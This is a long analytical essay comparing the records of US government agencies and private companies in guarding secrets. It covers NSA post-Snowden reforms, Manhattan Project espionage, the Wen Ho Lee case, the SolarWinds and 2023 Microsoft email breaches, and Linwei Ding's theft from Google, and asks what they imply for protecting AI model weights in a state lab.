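Anne Neuberger, then the agency's chief risk officer, describes the NSA's new approach in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). High-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data required approval from two authorised people. The agency monitored staff for unusual behaviour, and independent auditors looked for rule breaches.

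These are good rules for guarding weights, and requiring a second approval for each raw copy would take a lab little time. But the NSA took much longer to put the rules into practice than to announce them.

In 2016 the Defense Department Inspector General checked seven of the 40 measures, choosing ones that mattered most for insider threats. The NSA had fully carried out two and partly carried out two more, including the two-person rule. It had not effectively carried out the other three, which were to monitor everyone with special privileges, reduce the number of such people, and reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media.

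Auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. The NSA couldn't show how many people had held special privileges before the reforms, because it had relied on a spreadsheet that it no longer had. It made people reapply for permission to use removable media, counted the applications, and reported the total as a reduction from an earlier estimate that it couldn't support. The number then rose steadily for a year.

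The NSA called its progress "a good news story" and argued that no set of measures could remove all the risk, which the auditors accepted. But the agency had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete, and the auditors found that some of those were only partly finished.

The two-person rule remained a problem for years. Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018) reports that the NSA's inspector general found the rule still wasn't working properly in data centres and equipment rooms. The agency also lacked an authoritative inventory of its computer systems, as did OPM. Defense One (2019) found the same complaint about two-person access in a later audit, and Burgess (2022), a CIA veteran writing for a security-clearance news site, found it again more than eight years after Snowden's leak.

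It is hard to judge from the known thefts how much the reforms achieved. If the Shadow Brokers' files left the NSA in 2013, as their dates suggest, most of the reforms came too late to prevent that theft. Pho's case is a fairer test, since he kept taking material home for about 21 months after the reforms began. Martin continued for more than three years, but he worked at several agencies and it isn't clear how much of the later material came from the NSA. Both men had started long before the reforms, so the reforms may still have deterred others from starting.

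Part of the problem is probably that the two-person rule covered server rooms. It does little to stop an employee who is authorized to open a file at his desk from taking it home in his bag. For weights, the rule would have to require a second person's approval to copy them anywhere.

The NSA's programme did not cover the CIA, whose task force admitted that the agency had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches elsewhere. Schulte waited until he was alone, so a working two-person rule for the backups might well have stopped him. He would have needed an accomplice, and he was on bad terms with his colleagues.

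### What classification did and didn't prevent

None of the solved cases involved a foreign hacker who broke into a classified network from outside. At OPM, by contrast, a stolen password was enough. In 2020, Wyden cited media reports that the intelligence agencies' top-secret network still didn't use two-factor login, the same gap that had left OPM open to its intruder. But a stolen password is far less useful on a network that a hacker can't reach from the internet. An agency without monitoring may not notice a break-in, however, and the CIA conceded that this was true of most of its mission systems.

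Classification did much less to stop people who already had access. Snowden, Schulte, Martin and Pho had all passed the government's vetting, as had the spies in the wartime atomic bomb project. Training and non-disclosure agreements didn't help much either. Pho signed many such agreements, and Martin took security courses for years while he filled his house with classified material.

Private companies can also rely on the threat of prison, another supposed advantage of state secrecy. Schulte's 40-year sentence is frightening, but people who steal from companies go to prison too. According to the Justice Department, Peter Williams, a manager at the US defence contractor Trenchant, stole at least eight components of hacking tools over three years and sold them to a broker whose customers include the Russian government. He pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to more than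 seven years, longer than Pho's sentence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* puts his employer's loss at $35 million.

Williams's case is also a reason not to blame these losses on government as such. His privately run company made the same kind of product as the NSA and CIA units and lost it in the same way. Google, too, has had an employee copy its AI secrets. Government agencies and private companies both have to give some people access to the files so they can work on them.

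Perhaps the most worrying part of the state's record is that its insiders had so little help. Prosecutors said that Schulte acted out of revenge, and DW reports that the judge in Martin's case acknowledged there was no evidence Martin meant to pass anything on. As far as the public record shows, no foreign service recruited either man, told him which files to take or taught him how to avoid attention. On RAND's scale, SL3 should stop most insiders of this kind. A foreign service that wanted a lab's weights could offer a disgruntled researcher money, equipment and years of advice.

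## Atomic spies and missing tapes at Los Alamos

Soviet intelligence gave insiders this kind of patient help during the Second World War. Its main target was the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs and that people now invoke when they propose a secret government AI project. The project leaked badly, above all from Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Half a century later, the same laboratory lost track of computer tapes containing weapons data, a case that more closely resembles a theft of model weights.

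### Behind two fences

General Leslie Groves, the army officer who ran the project, originally wanted the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. He backed down when many potential recruits objected, but the site still became a military post. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, the technical area had a nine-and-a-half-foot fence with barbed wire, an alarm and 159 floodlights, and a second fence enclosed the whole town. Everyone needed a security clearance and a pass. From December 1943 censors read private mail, and security officers listened to some long-distance calls. Until the autumn of 1944 residents could leave the area only in emergencies.

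The rules inside the fence were looser. Groves favoured compartmentalisation, in which people learn only what their own job requires. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, thought the scientists had to talk freely to get the work done. They compromised on a weekly colloquium for scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information. Night patrols collected about thirty documents a week that scientists had forgotten to lock up.

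Wartime security caught no spies at Los Alamos, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015). Security officers did better at Berkeley, where they noticed Soviet approaches to physicists and had some of the physicists drafted into the army, which could post them away from sensitive work. The project's own history, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), records about 100 suspected espionage cases and more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorized people.

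### How three spies got in

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain when the Nazis took power. He joined the British bomb programme in 1941 and offered its secrets to the Soviet Union later that year. Coldspur's *The Mysterious Affair at Peierls (Part 2)*, by an independent researcher, describes how British ministries put him to work before the formal checks were complete, which later horrified some officers in MI5, Britain's domestic security service.

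Fuchs came to the United States in 1943 with a team of British scientists. According to an FBI file on the case, the Manhattan Project never asked for an investigation of him or anyone else on the team. Groves had accepted Britain's assurance that it had cleared them all, and a 1943 agreement barred the FBI from investigating people on the project unless the army asked.

Fuchs's name appeared on a captured German list of Communists and Soviet agents and in a notebook from a Canadian spy case. According to Time's *SPIES*, nobody connected the name with the physicist for a long time. After he returned to Britain in 1946, MI5 reviewed his record, including the pre-war allegations of communist activity, and found nothing incriminating, as MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* acknowledges. Codebreakers finally exposed him by reading Soviet messages. He confessed in January 1950 and was sentenced to 14 years in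 prison.

Theodore Hall was an American who did not need an ally's paperwork to get into Los Alamos. He had graduated from Harvard at 18, and at 19 he was the youngest scientist at the laboratory when he volunteered to spy for the Soviets in the autumn of 1944. The FBI learned of his spying in the early 1950s, but the government never charged him because he admitted nothing and it would not reveal its codebreaking in court.

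Soviet intelligence recruited David Greenglass, an army machinist, in November 1944, and he passed information through his wife and his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. When he left the army in 1946, his handlers urged him to study at the University of Chicago so that he could return to atomic research, and offered to pay his tuition. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) records that the university rejected him.

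Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, lists what each man gave away. Much of it concerned implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by surrounding the core with explosives that squeeze it inwards:

- Fuchs passed British research from 1941 and very detailed documents on the implosion bomb in 1945.
- Hall described the implosion bomb and ways to purify plutonium.
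- Greenglass gave details of the explosive lenses, which focus the blast on the core, and of the initiator, which starts the chain reaction.

Compartmentalization may have limited the damage Greenglass could do, since he mostly gave away what he handled at work, but it did little to limit Fuchs, who worked in the theoretical division.

There may have been a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that historians identified him about 75 years after he began spying.

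### Why the checks missed them

The project needed some of the world's best physicists within months, so it could not be selective about their politics. Many American physicists had belonged to the Communist Party before the war, and most of them never spied. Excluding everyone with a left-wing past would have kept out Fuchs, but also many loyal people.

Most of the spies acted from conviction. Ord notes that they often reacted with disgust even to offers of pay for their time, so an investigator looking for unexplained money would have found none. The Soviet Union was also then an ally, and Fuchs later said it had a right to know about the bomb. His colleagues were astonished to learn that he was a spy. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Fuchs probably regarded as his closest friend at Los Alamos, told the FBI that the two had talked almost every night about subjects such as politics and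 the laboratory's security.

The Department of Energy's historians think it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out of Los Alamos. Their department inherited the laboratory, so they may judge it leniently. They are probably right about Hall, who had almost no past to investigate. Fuchs seems to have been easier to stop, since a check that combined the British and captured German records would have raised obvious questions.

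An AI lab would recruit under similar pressure. By some measures, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, according to AI Frontiers, and background checks can take months or years. Communism no longer attracts many people, but Ord suggests that a belief in open technology could play a similar role. A researcher who thinks that no government should monopolise advanced AI might leak a model without having any foreign money or debts that could expose him.

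### How much time the Soviets saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design almost identical to the one the Americans had tested in July 1945. According to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in November 1950 that Fuchs alone had saved the Soviets one to two years. The Department of Energy estimates that all the spies together saved them at least 12 to 18 months.

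The historian Richard Rhodes estimates that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by two years, mostly because of a single fact. In March 1943, Soviet scientists learned from espionage that a reactor could make plutonium and that plutonium would work in a bomb. Rhodes thinks they would otherwise have found this out in August 1945. The source was probably Fuchs, who was still in Britain. If Rhodes is right, the most valuable leak happened well before any of the three spies reached Los Alamos, and security there could not have stopped it.

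Wellerstein doubts that anyone can reliably estimate how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union, because Soviet scientists repeated the work themselves. Igor Kurchatov, who led them, could not tell his colleagues about the stolen documents, so he suggested promising lines of research at meetings and seminars and let them find the answers, according to a Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) summary of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the project, feared that the documents were a trick. Even when Fuchs's full description of the bomb arrived, Kurchatov's deputy and his team checked everything, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

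Materials also limited how fast the Soviets could build a bomb. They had to find uranium, make very pure graphite and build reactors, partly with prison labour. Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany had brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. One to two years therefore seems a reasonable but rough estimate of the time that spying saved. On that estimate, the spies would have cut the American nuclear monopoly from five or six years to four.

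### What secrecy achieved

Groves's first aim was to keep the project from Germany, and he succeeded. The British secretly recorded captured German physicists as they heard about Hiroshima, and most of them seemed genuinely amazed. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, also found questions that German intelligence had sent by early 1945 to an agent the FBI secretly controlled. The Germans wanted to know where America produced heavy water, a material for one kind of reactor, and apparently had no idea that the project had already built enormous reactors of another kind.

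Security was only part of the reason Germany failed to steal the secrets of Los Alamos. American and British agencies had compromised the German spy networks, and German physicists were so sure of their lead that they hardly looked into Allied work. Soviet spies tried harder and had far more sympathisers to recruit.

Secrecy also attracted attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed that the research had become secret and wrote to Stalin. If a state AI lab hired well-known researchers who then stopped publishing, a foreign service could guess the same about their work.

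The hydrogen bomb seems to have stayed secret for longer than the atomic bomb. What Fuchs passed on about it was misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. The Soviets tested a weapon of their own design in 1953 and one similar to the American design in 1955.

### The Wen Ho Lee case

Wen Ho Lee, a US citizen born in Taiwan, worked in X Division, the guarded Los Alamos unit that designs nuclear weapons. Between 1993 and 1997 he collected weapons files on the laboratory's classified computer system, moved them to the unclassified part, which could be reached from the internet, and copied them onto portable tapes. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001) puts the total at more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages. Lee also sent files to a workstation in a trailer elsewhere on the site, where staff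 often left the doors open, according to testimony in Route Fifty's *FBI uses computer forensics in case against Lee* (2000).

The FBI was investigating Lee on suspicion of giving China the design of the W-88, a modern US warhead, but never found evidence that he had. Investigators discovered the copying only after the energy secretary fired him in March 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). Seven of his ten tapes were missing.

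The Senate report lists earlier chances to catch Lee. In 1994 the government received credible information that he had helped Chinese scientists with computer codes, but nobody examined his computer. In 1997 the Justice Department turned down the FBI's request for electronic surveillance. In December 1998 contractors wrongly reported that he had passed a lie-detector test, when, by his own account, the tapes were still in his office. Officials already had concerns about Lee but missed what he was doing, as CIA officials did with Schulte.

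In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear weapons data, but none of espionage. Stephen Younger, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, testified that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance". Lee went to jail without bail and spent much of his time there in solitary confinement.

The case against Lee then collapsed. An FBI agent took back testimony that Lee had behaved deceptively, according to a New York Times report, *U.S. to Reduce Case Against Scientist to a Single Charge*. On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information and went free after about nine months in custody. *Statement by FBI Director Louis J. Freeh* defended the deal as a way to get Lee's cooperation in finding out what had happened to the files.

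ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea* reports that Judge James Parker apologised to Lee for the way the government had held him. But Parker also told Lee that the crime was serious and deserved punishment, according to the transcript in The New York Times' *Statement of Judge In Los Alamos Case* (2000). Sources disagree about whether the files were classified. The Senate report describes them as Secret and Confidential, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, an account of the suspected thefts, they were not classified at the time.

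By then Congress had reorganised the weapons laboratories. In June 1999 a presidential advisory board called the Energy Department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy" and urged that a separate or semi-independent agency run the nuclear weapons programme. The National Nuclear Security Administration opened within the department on 1 March 2000. Clearer management might have helped at OPM too, but creating a new agency does not by itself stop an employee from moving files off a classified system.

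### The price of a wrong suspicion

The W-88 theory put Lee under suspicion of a crime that nobody could prove, and it distracted the FBI from the copying he really did. The Senate report criticises the bureau for focusing only on the warhead.

The effect on the laboratory's staff is harder to measure, since there seems to be no good count of people who left or refused to work there because of the case. There are signs of anger. Voice Media Group's *Spies, Lies & Portable Tapes* reports that several scientific organisations protested to the attorney general about Lee's treatment. In NNBW's *Another twist in nuclear secrets case*, a Los Alamos safety engineer says Lee deserved a national apology.

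Lee claimed that prosecutors had singled him out because he was Chinese-American. The Senate report rejects this. Lee dropped the claim as part of his plea, when the government was facing a deadline to hand over documents on the subject, so no court ruled on it. Fear of unfair treatment may affect recruitment as much as unfair treatment itself. An AI lab that treated Chinese-born researchers as likely spies would put off a large part of the field, and companies would gladly hire the researchers it lost.

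### Blueprints, codes and weights

Even with Fuchs's description of the bomb's design, the Soviets needed four more years and a vast industrial effort to build one. Stolen model weights would be ready to run. A foreign state could test them by asking the model questions, so it would have less reason than Beria did to suspect disinformation.

Lee's files were closer to weights than Fuchs's drawings were. At a hearing of the Senate Intelligence Committee, a speaker described them as programs that simulate a thermonuclear explosion, the exact dimensions and materials of modern weapons, and data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests. Like weights, they held the results of decades of expensive work in a form a computer could use immediately. But Younger assumed in his warning that the thief also had someone who knew how to use the codes, and someone would still have to build the weapon. Running a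 stolen language model takes some skill, but people can then use it just by typing.

Wellerstein explains that Groves and the better-informed generals wanted secrecy to make the bomb slower and more expensive for other countries to copy, but did not expect it to keep the bomb from them forever. That aim is sensible for knowledge, which leaks in pieces, but anyone who steals one complete copy of the weights has the whole model.

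Weights are easier to protect than bomb designs in one respect, because nobody can memorize them, whereas Fuchs could carry the important ideas in his head. Ord expects that an AI project with security as tight as wartime Los Alamos would still leak its key ideas within roughly two months to two years. But the weights would have to leave through a machine, as Lee's files did, and Lee could not have used his route if the classified system had had no path to the unclassified one. Most researchers don't need a raw copy of the weights, so a state lab could let them talk as freely as Oppenheimer wanted and still deny them access to the file.

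## SolarWinds and the 2023 Microsoft email breach

Keeping most researchers away from the weights does little to stop an intruder who gets in through the lab's own software. In a supply-chain attack, the intruder first breaches a supplier, then reaches the target through the supplier's software, hardware or service. Governments and companies buy many of the same products, so these attacks can expose both to the same intruder at the same time. This allows a fairer comparison of the two than a theft from one agency or one laboratory.

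### A routine update

The main official account of the SolarWinds attack is the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). SolarWinds, a Texan company, sells Orion, software that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Hackers from Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, were inside the company's network as early as January 2019. They tried out test code in Orion, and in February 2020 they hid a backdoor in a file that SolarWinds sent out with its updates from late March to early June. Customers who installed it were following standard security advice to keep software up to date.

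The backdoor lay dormant for about two weeks to avoid detection. It then sent information about the customer's network to the hackers, who pursued the customers whose secrets mattered to an intelligence service. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received a tampered update, but that the hackers broke into fewer than 100.

The White House count was a little higher. In February 2021, Anne Neuberger of the White House said the hackers had entered nine federal agencies and about 100 companies (Fox, 2021, *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies*). The hackers did not rely on Orion alone, so her count may include victims they reached by other methods.

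Neuberger did not name the agencies. Gizmodo, citing the Washington Post, lists the departments of State, Homeland Security, Energy, Justice, Commerce and the Treasury, the National Institutes of Health, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration. A Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *The DOJ Detected the SolarWinds Hack 6 Months Earlier Than First Disclosed* also includes the Defense Department, and lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the corporate victims, some of which are among the richest and most technically skilled firms in the world.

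### FireEye and the missed warning

FireEye, a private security company that was itself a victim, found the attack in November 2020 and made it public on 13 December in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). Dark Reading reports that FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told the Senate the hackers had been in the company's network for several months. They might work for three hours one day and then do nothing for a week. It is hard to judge the agencies very harshly when a company that specializes in finding hackers took months to notice them.

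The Justice Department nearly found the hackers first. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes a Wired report that the department noticed strange traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion in late May 2020, but didn't realise what it had found. SolarWinds was still distributing the tampered updates at the time, so a correct diagnosis might have spared some customers entirely.

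Neuberger said the intelligence agencies had missed the attack because the hackers launched it from inside the United States and the agencies largely have "no visibility into private-sector networks". A state lab could invite those agencies to watch its network, which would be an advantage over a company. But nobody in government recognised the hackers on federal civilian networks either, and Neuberger partly blamed the government's "culture and authorities" for that.

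Poor records then slowed the response. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian federal networks, asked agencies about the intrusion. Of the 23 that answered, six said they couldn't gather enough data to work out what had happened on their networks, GAO found. Some agencies kept their logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, although the hackers had been inside for months. An official from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies said that different classification levels also made it slow and difficult to share information about the attack.

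### One key for every mailbox

In 2023 the weak supplier was Microsoft, which runs Exchange Online, an email service for governments and companies. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the mail servers admit anyone who presents it. A thief with the signing key can make valid tokens and skip the login.

A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, obtained one of these keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up after SolarWinds to investigate serious incidents, examined the breach. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reports that from May 2023 the hackers read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador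 to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft used to replace keys of this type by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage, and it had no alarm to warn staff that a key was too old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts such as Hotmail, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too. This gave the hackers access to practically any Exchange Online account in the world.

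Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key but still did not know when the board finished its review in March 2024. The same group had broken into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects the two breaches are connected but has no direct evidence.

Two-factor login would have hindered the OPM intruder, but it would have made little difference here because the hackers used forged tokens instead of logging in. A lab that kept its weights in a commercial cloud could vet its staff and protect every account, and still lose the weights to someone with a forged token. The board notes that the stolen key could have opened other Microsoft cloud applications besides email.

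### Big Yellow Taxi

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On 15 June 2023 its security team saw odd activity in its mail systems, and the next day an alert the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert compared the programs opening mailboxes with the usual pattern. It had given false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway and called Microsoft that day.

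The State Department could detect the breach because it had bought Microsoft's more expensive licence, which included a log of every mail item opened. It also had staff who had spent three years learning to interpret unusual mailbox access. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail.

The Commerce Department didn't have the licence or the log. Microsoft told it on 23 June that it was a victim, and later records showed that the hackers had first got in on 6 June. Microsoft could turn on the better logging from then on, but it couldn't recover data it had never collected. British victims had the same problem. Two departments of the same government used the same product, but only one could detect the hackers, so government ownership is a poor guide to how well a particular lab would monitor its network.

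### Why the board blamed Microsoft

The board concluded that the breach "was preventable and should never have occurred". It found that Microsoft could have stopped or limited the theft by retiring the key, rejecting consumer keys on government accounts or watching for tokens its own system had not issued. Other large cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. They had learned from earlier attacks on login systems, including one on Google in 2009 that investigators connect to Storm-0558.

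Microsoft's public statements made matters worse by leading customers to think they knew how the hackers had got in. In September 2023 the company said the hackers had probably taken the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when its software fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

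The board also cited a second breach, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. Hackers whom the US government links to the SVR, the service that attacked SolarWinds, had read senior staff's email and later accessed some of Microsoft's source code. The board concluded that Microsoft's corporate culture gave security too little priority, and it recommended that the company consider delaying new cloud features until it had made substantial security improvements.

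The board was created by the government and may have found it easier to criticise Microsoft than the agencies that depended on it. But the board included people from industry, and Microsoft cooperated fully and admitted most of the facts. After the report came out, one member credited Microsoft with significant work on its old systems since the breach (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*).

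### SharePoint and the nuclear weapons agency

A lab that avoids Microsoft's cloud by running the company's software on its own servers can still be attacked, as hackers showed in July 2025. They used a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's program for storing and sharing documents. Quartz reports that the flaw affected only customers who ran SharePoint on their own servers. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) cites Microsoft's statement that three Chinese groups had been exploiting SharePoint since at least 7 July, and puts the number of affected organisations in the hundreds.

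The victims of the Microsoft SharePoint hack included the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency Congress created after the scandals at Los Alamos. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) quotes an unnamed person who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to be lost. The Energy Department's press secretary later confirmed the intrusion on the record, in comments reported in Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025).

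Israel National News reports that the department called the damage minimal and cited its wide use of Microsoft's cloud as one reason. Two years earlier, hackers had entered the State Department's email through that cloud. Neither the cloud nor self-run servers looks clearly safer, and a lab would probably do better to choose the one it has the staff to run well.

The NNSA, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, had also been a SolarWinds victim, according to PubKGroup. Foreign hackers therefore breached the agency twice in about five years, both times through ordinary commercial software.

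### Who recovered faster

Recovery seems to have depended more on who ran the software than on whether the victim was public or private. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key on 24 June 2023, eight days after the State Department's call, and finished the other repairs by 3 July. Because Microsoft ran the service, the fix protected every customer at once. The company announced the breach on 11 July. Some victims mistook Microsoft's private warnings for spam and ignored them until the FBI contacted them.

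After SolarWinds, by contrast, each victim had to search its own network. In August 2021, eight months after FireEye's announcement, four agencies told CISA that they had either completed the steps for evicting the hackers with some deviations or still planned to complete them. CISA was fairly confident that the hackers had gone, but GAO warned that they might have left other ways in. There seems to be no comparable record for the 100 or so companies, so it is unclear whether they evicted the hackers more quickly.

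When organisations share a product, one customer that detects a breach can warn the others. FireEye's discovery alerted nine agencies, and the State Department's call led Microsoft to 21 other organisations. A state lab that wrote all its own software would avoid its suppliers' mistakes, but it would have no other customers to warn it of a breach.

### What a state lab would inherit

A state lab would almost certainly train its models on chips designed by private companies, with commercial or open-source software, and perhaps in a rented data centre. It could use these products more carefully than a company would, but it would have little control over how they were made. Bing (2021), reporting for Reuters, says that several of the SolarWinds victims were technology companies that the hackers had entered to reach others. The lab's attackers could likewise look for a weak point at the lab or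 at any of its suppliers.

Hardware is harder to check than software. GAO notes that an attacker can interfere with equipment during manufacture, assembly or delivery. In fiscal 2018, US authorities seized 213 shipments of network equipment with fake trademarks. Counterfeiters usually want money, not secrets, but the seizures suggest that equipment of unknown origin can easily enter the market.

Neither the SolarWinds hack nor the 2023 breach is known to have involved the theft of as much data as a frontier model's weights contain. If the 60,000 emails stolen from the State Department averaged 100 kilobytes each, which is a guess, they totaled 6 gigabytes, or 0.3 percent of the size of a two-terabyte weights file. A cap on outgoing traffic would therefore have hindered these hackers far less than it would hinder someone stealing weights.

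### How far an air gap helps

The available accounts suggest that neither campaign reached classified systems. The Justice Department said the SolarWinds hackers had reached about 3 percent of its employees' mailboxes but no classified systems, and the NNSA's anonymous source said much the same in 2025. These claims come from the victims or people close to them, and outsiders can't check them, but the way the attacks worked makes them plausible. Orion's backdoor had to contact the hackers' server before they could use it, and a forged token is useless against a computer the hackers can't reach.

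Computers behind an air gap still need software, and someone has to carry it in. A tampered update would install there as it did elsewhere. It couldn't communicate with the attackers, so it would be a poor tool for stealing weights unless an insider or a removable drive carried the data out. It could still run commands written in advance, for example to damage the weights or switch off the logs.

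The lab could test each update and wait before installing it. With Orion, a test shorter than two weeks would have found nothing, and a lab would have had to wait more than eight months for FireEye's warning. An ordinary network can't safely go that long without security fixes. WannaCry's victims had put off an update for only two months. An isolated network can wait longer because outsiders have no direct way to attack its unpatched flaws. Allowing this delay may be the most useful way an air gap protects against supply-chain attacks.

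The air gap also depends on people using the right computers. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) announced an inquiry into the processing of classified information on unapproved systems at an NNSA laboratory in Santa Barbara, California. The notice is not a finding of guilt. But if staff at a nuclear weapons agency did use unapproved systems for classified work, 25 years after the Wen Ho Lee case, an AI lab should expect some of its researchers to make the same mistake.

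## AI companies as targets of foreign spying

A state lab that guarded its weights less well than companies guard theirs would give foreign intelligence services an easier target than they have now. Companies' security is hard to assess because they publish no security audits like those of OPM or NASA. The public evidence consists of one thoroughly documented theft at Google, a few intrusions, the companies' own promises, and estimates by outsiders who know the industry.

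### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI supercomputers. In May 2022 he began copying confidential files about those machines. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he copied data from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 500 files.

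Google's defences were far better than OPM's. Every employee had to use two-factor login, and only staff whose work required it could open the most sensitive files. Google logged uploads to outside storage services, compared where people scanned their badges with where they logged in, and limited network access for employees travelling to China. These measures did not stop Ding. According to the indictment, moving the files through the Notes app helped him avoid immediate detection.

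Ding had two other jobs that Google didn't know about. Around June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, and he spent almost five months in China that winter, partly to raise money for it. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build systems for training large AI models. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting it, an intern scanned his badge at Google so he would seem to be at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

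Google first caught Ding in December 2023, when he uploaded another batch of files. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and on 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He resigned on 26 December, having already booked a one-way ticket to Beijing. About three days later, Google learned that he had pitched Zhisuan to investors there as its chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

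He signed a statement swearing that he no longer had the stolen files, but it was probably false within days. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which would have been after he signed the statement.

Unlike the CIA after Schulte's theft, Google had the records to reconstruct what Ding had taken. But when it caught Ding with one batch of files, it seems to have taken his word that there were no others. A lab that finds a researcher making one unauthorised copy should check for more, since checking takes very little effort.

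The stolen files covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on other firms' chips, a network card and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. According to evidence at trial, they ran to more than 2,000 pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 14,000 pages in total, of which 105 contained trade secrets. None of the published lists of stolen material includes model weights.

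The Ding case is limited evidence about the security of weights, because two terabytes can't be pasted into a notes app, and a transfer of that size would be much easier to notice than a few hundred PDFs. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) points out that a company's research secrets are harder to protect than its weights, since a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines of code. Ding's success shows that Google was bad at keeping knowledge from leaking, but its weights may have been much safer.

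### A conviction for theft, but not for espionage

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which in US law means stealing such secrets to benefit a foreign government. The jury deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Ding's lawyers had argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors. If the lawyers were even partly right, Google's need-to-know rule was looser in practice than the indictment implies.

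In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdict, as Reuters' *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. Prosecutors had shown the jury Ding's application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach "the international level" in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after the main run of uploads had ended. The Justice Department is appealing against the judge's decision, and Ding is appealing against his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

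The best-documented theft of AI secrets from a company has not so far been proven to be foreign spying. Ding seems to have stolen mainly for his own start-up. But if one engineer could take the files for a year without Google noticing, a foreign intelligence agent in the same job could presumably have done so too, and would have had no reason to advertise the stolen material to investors.

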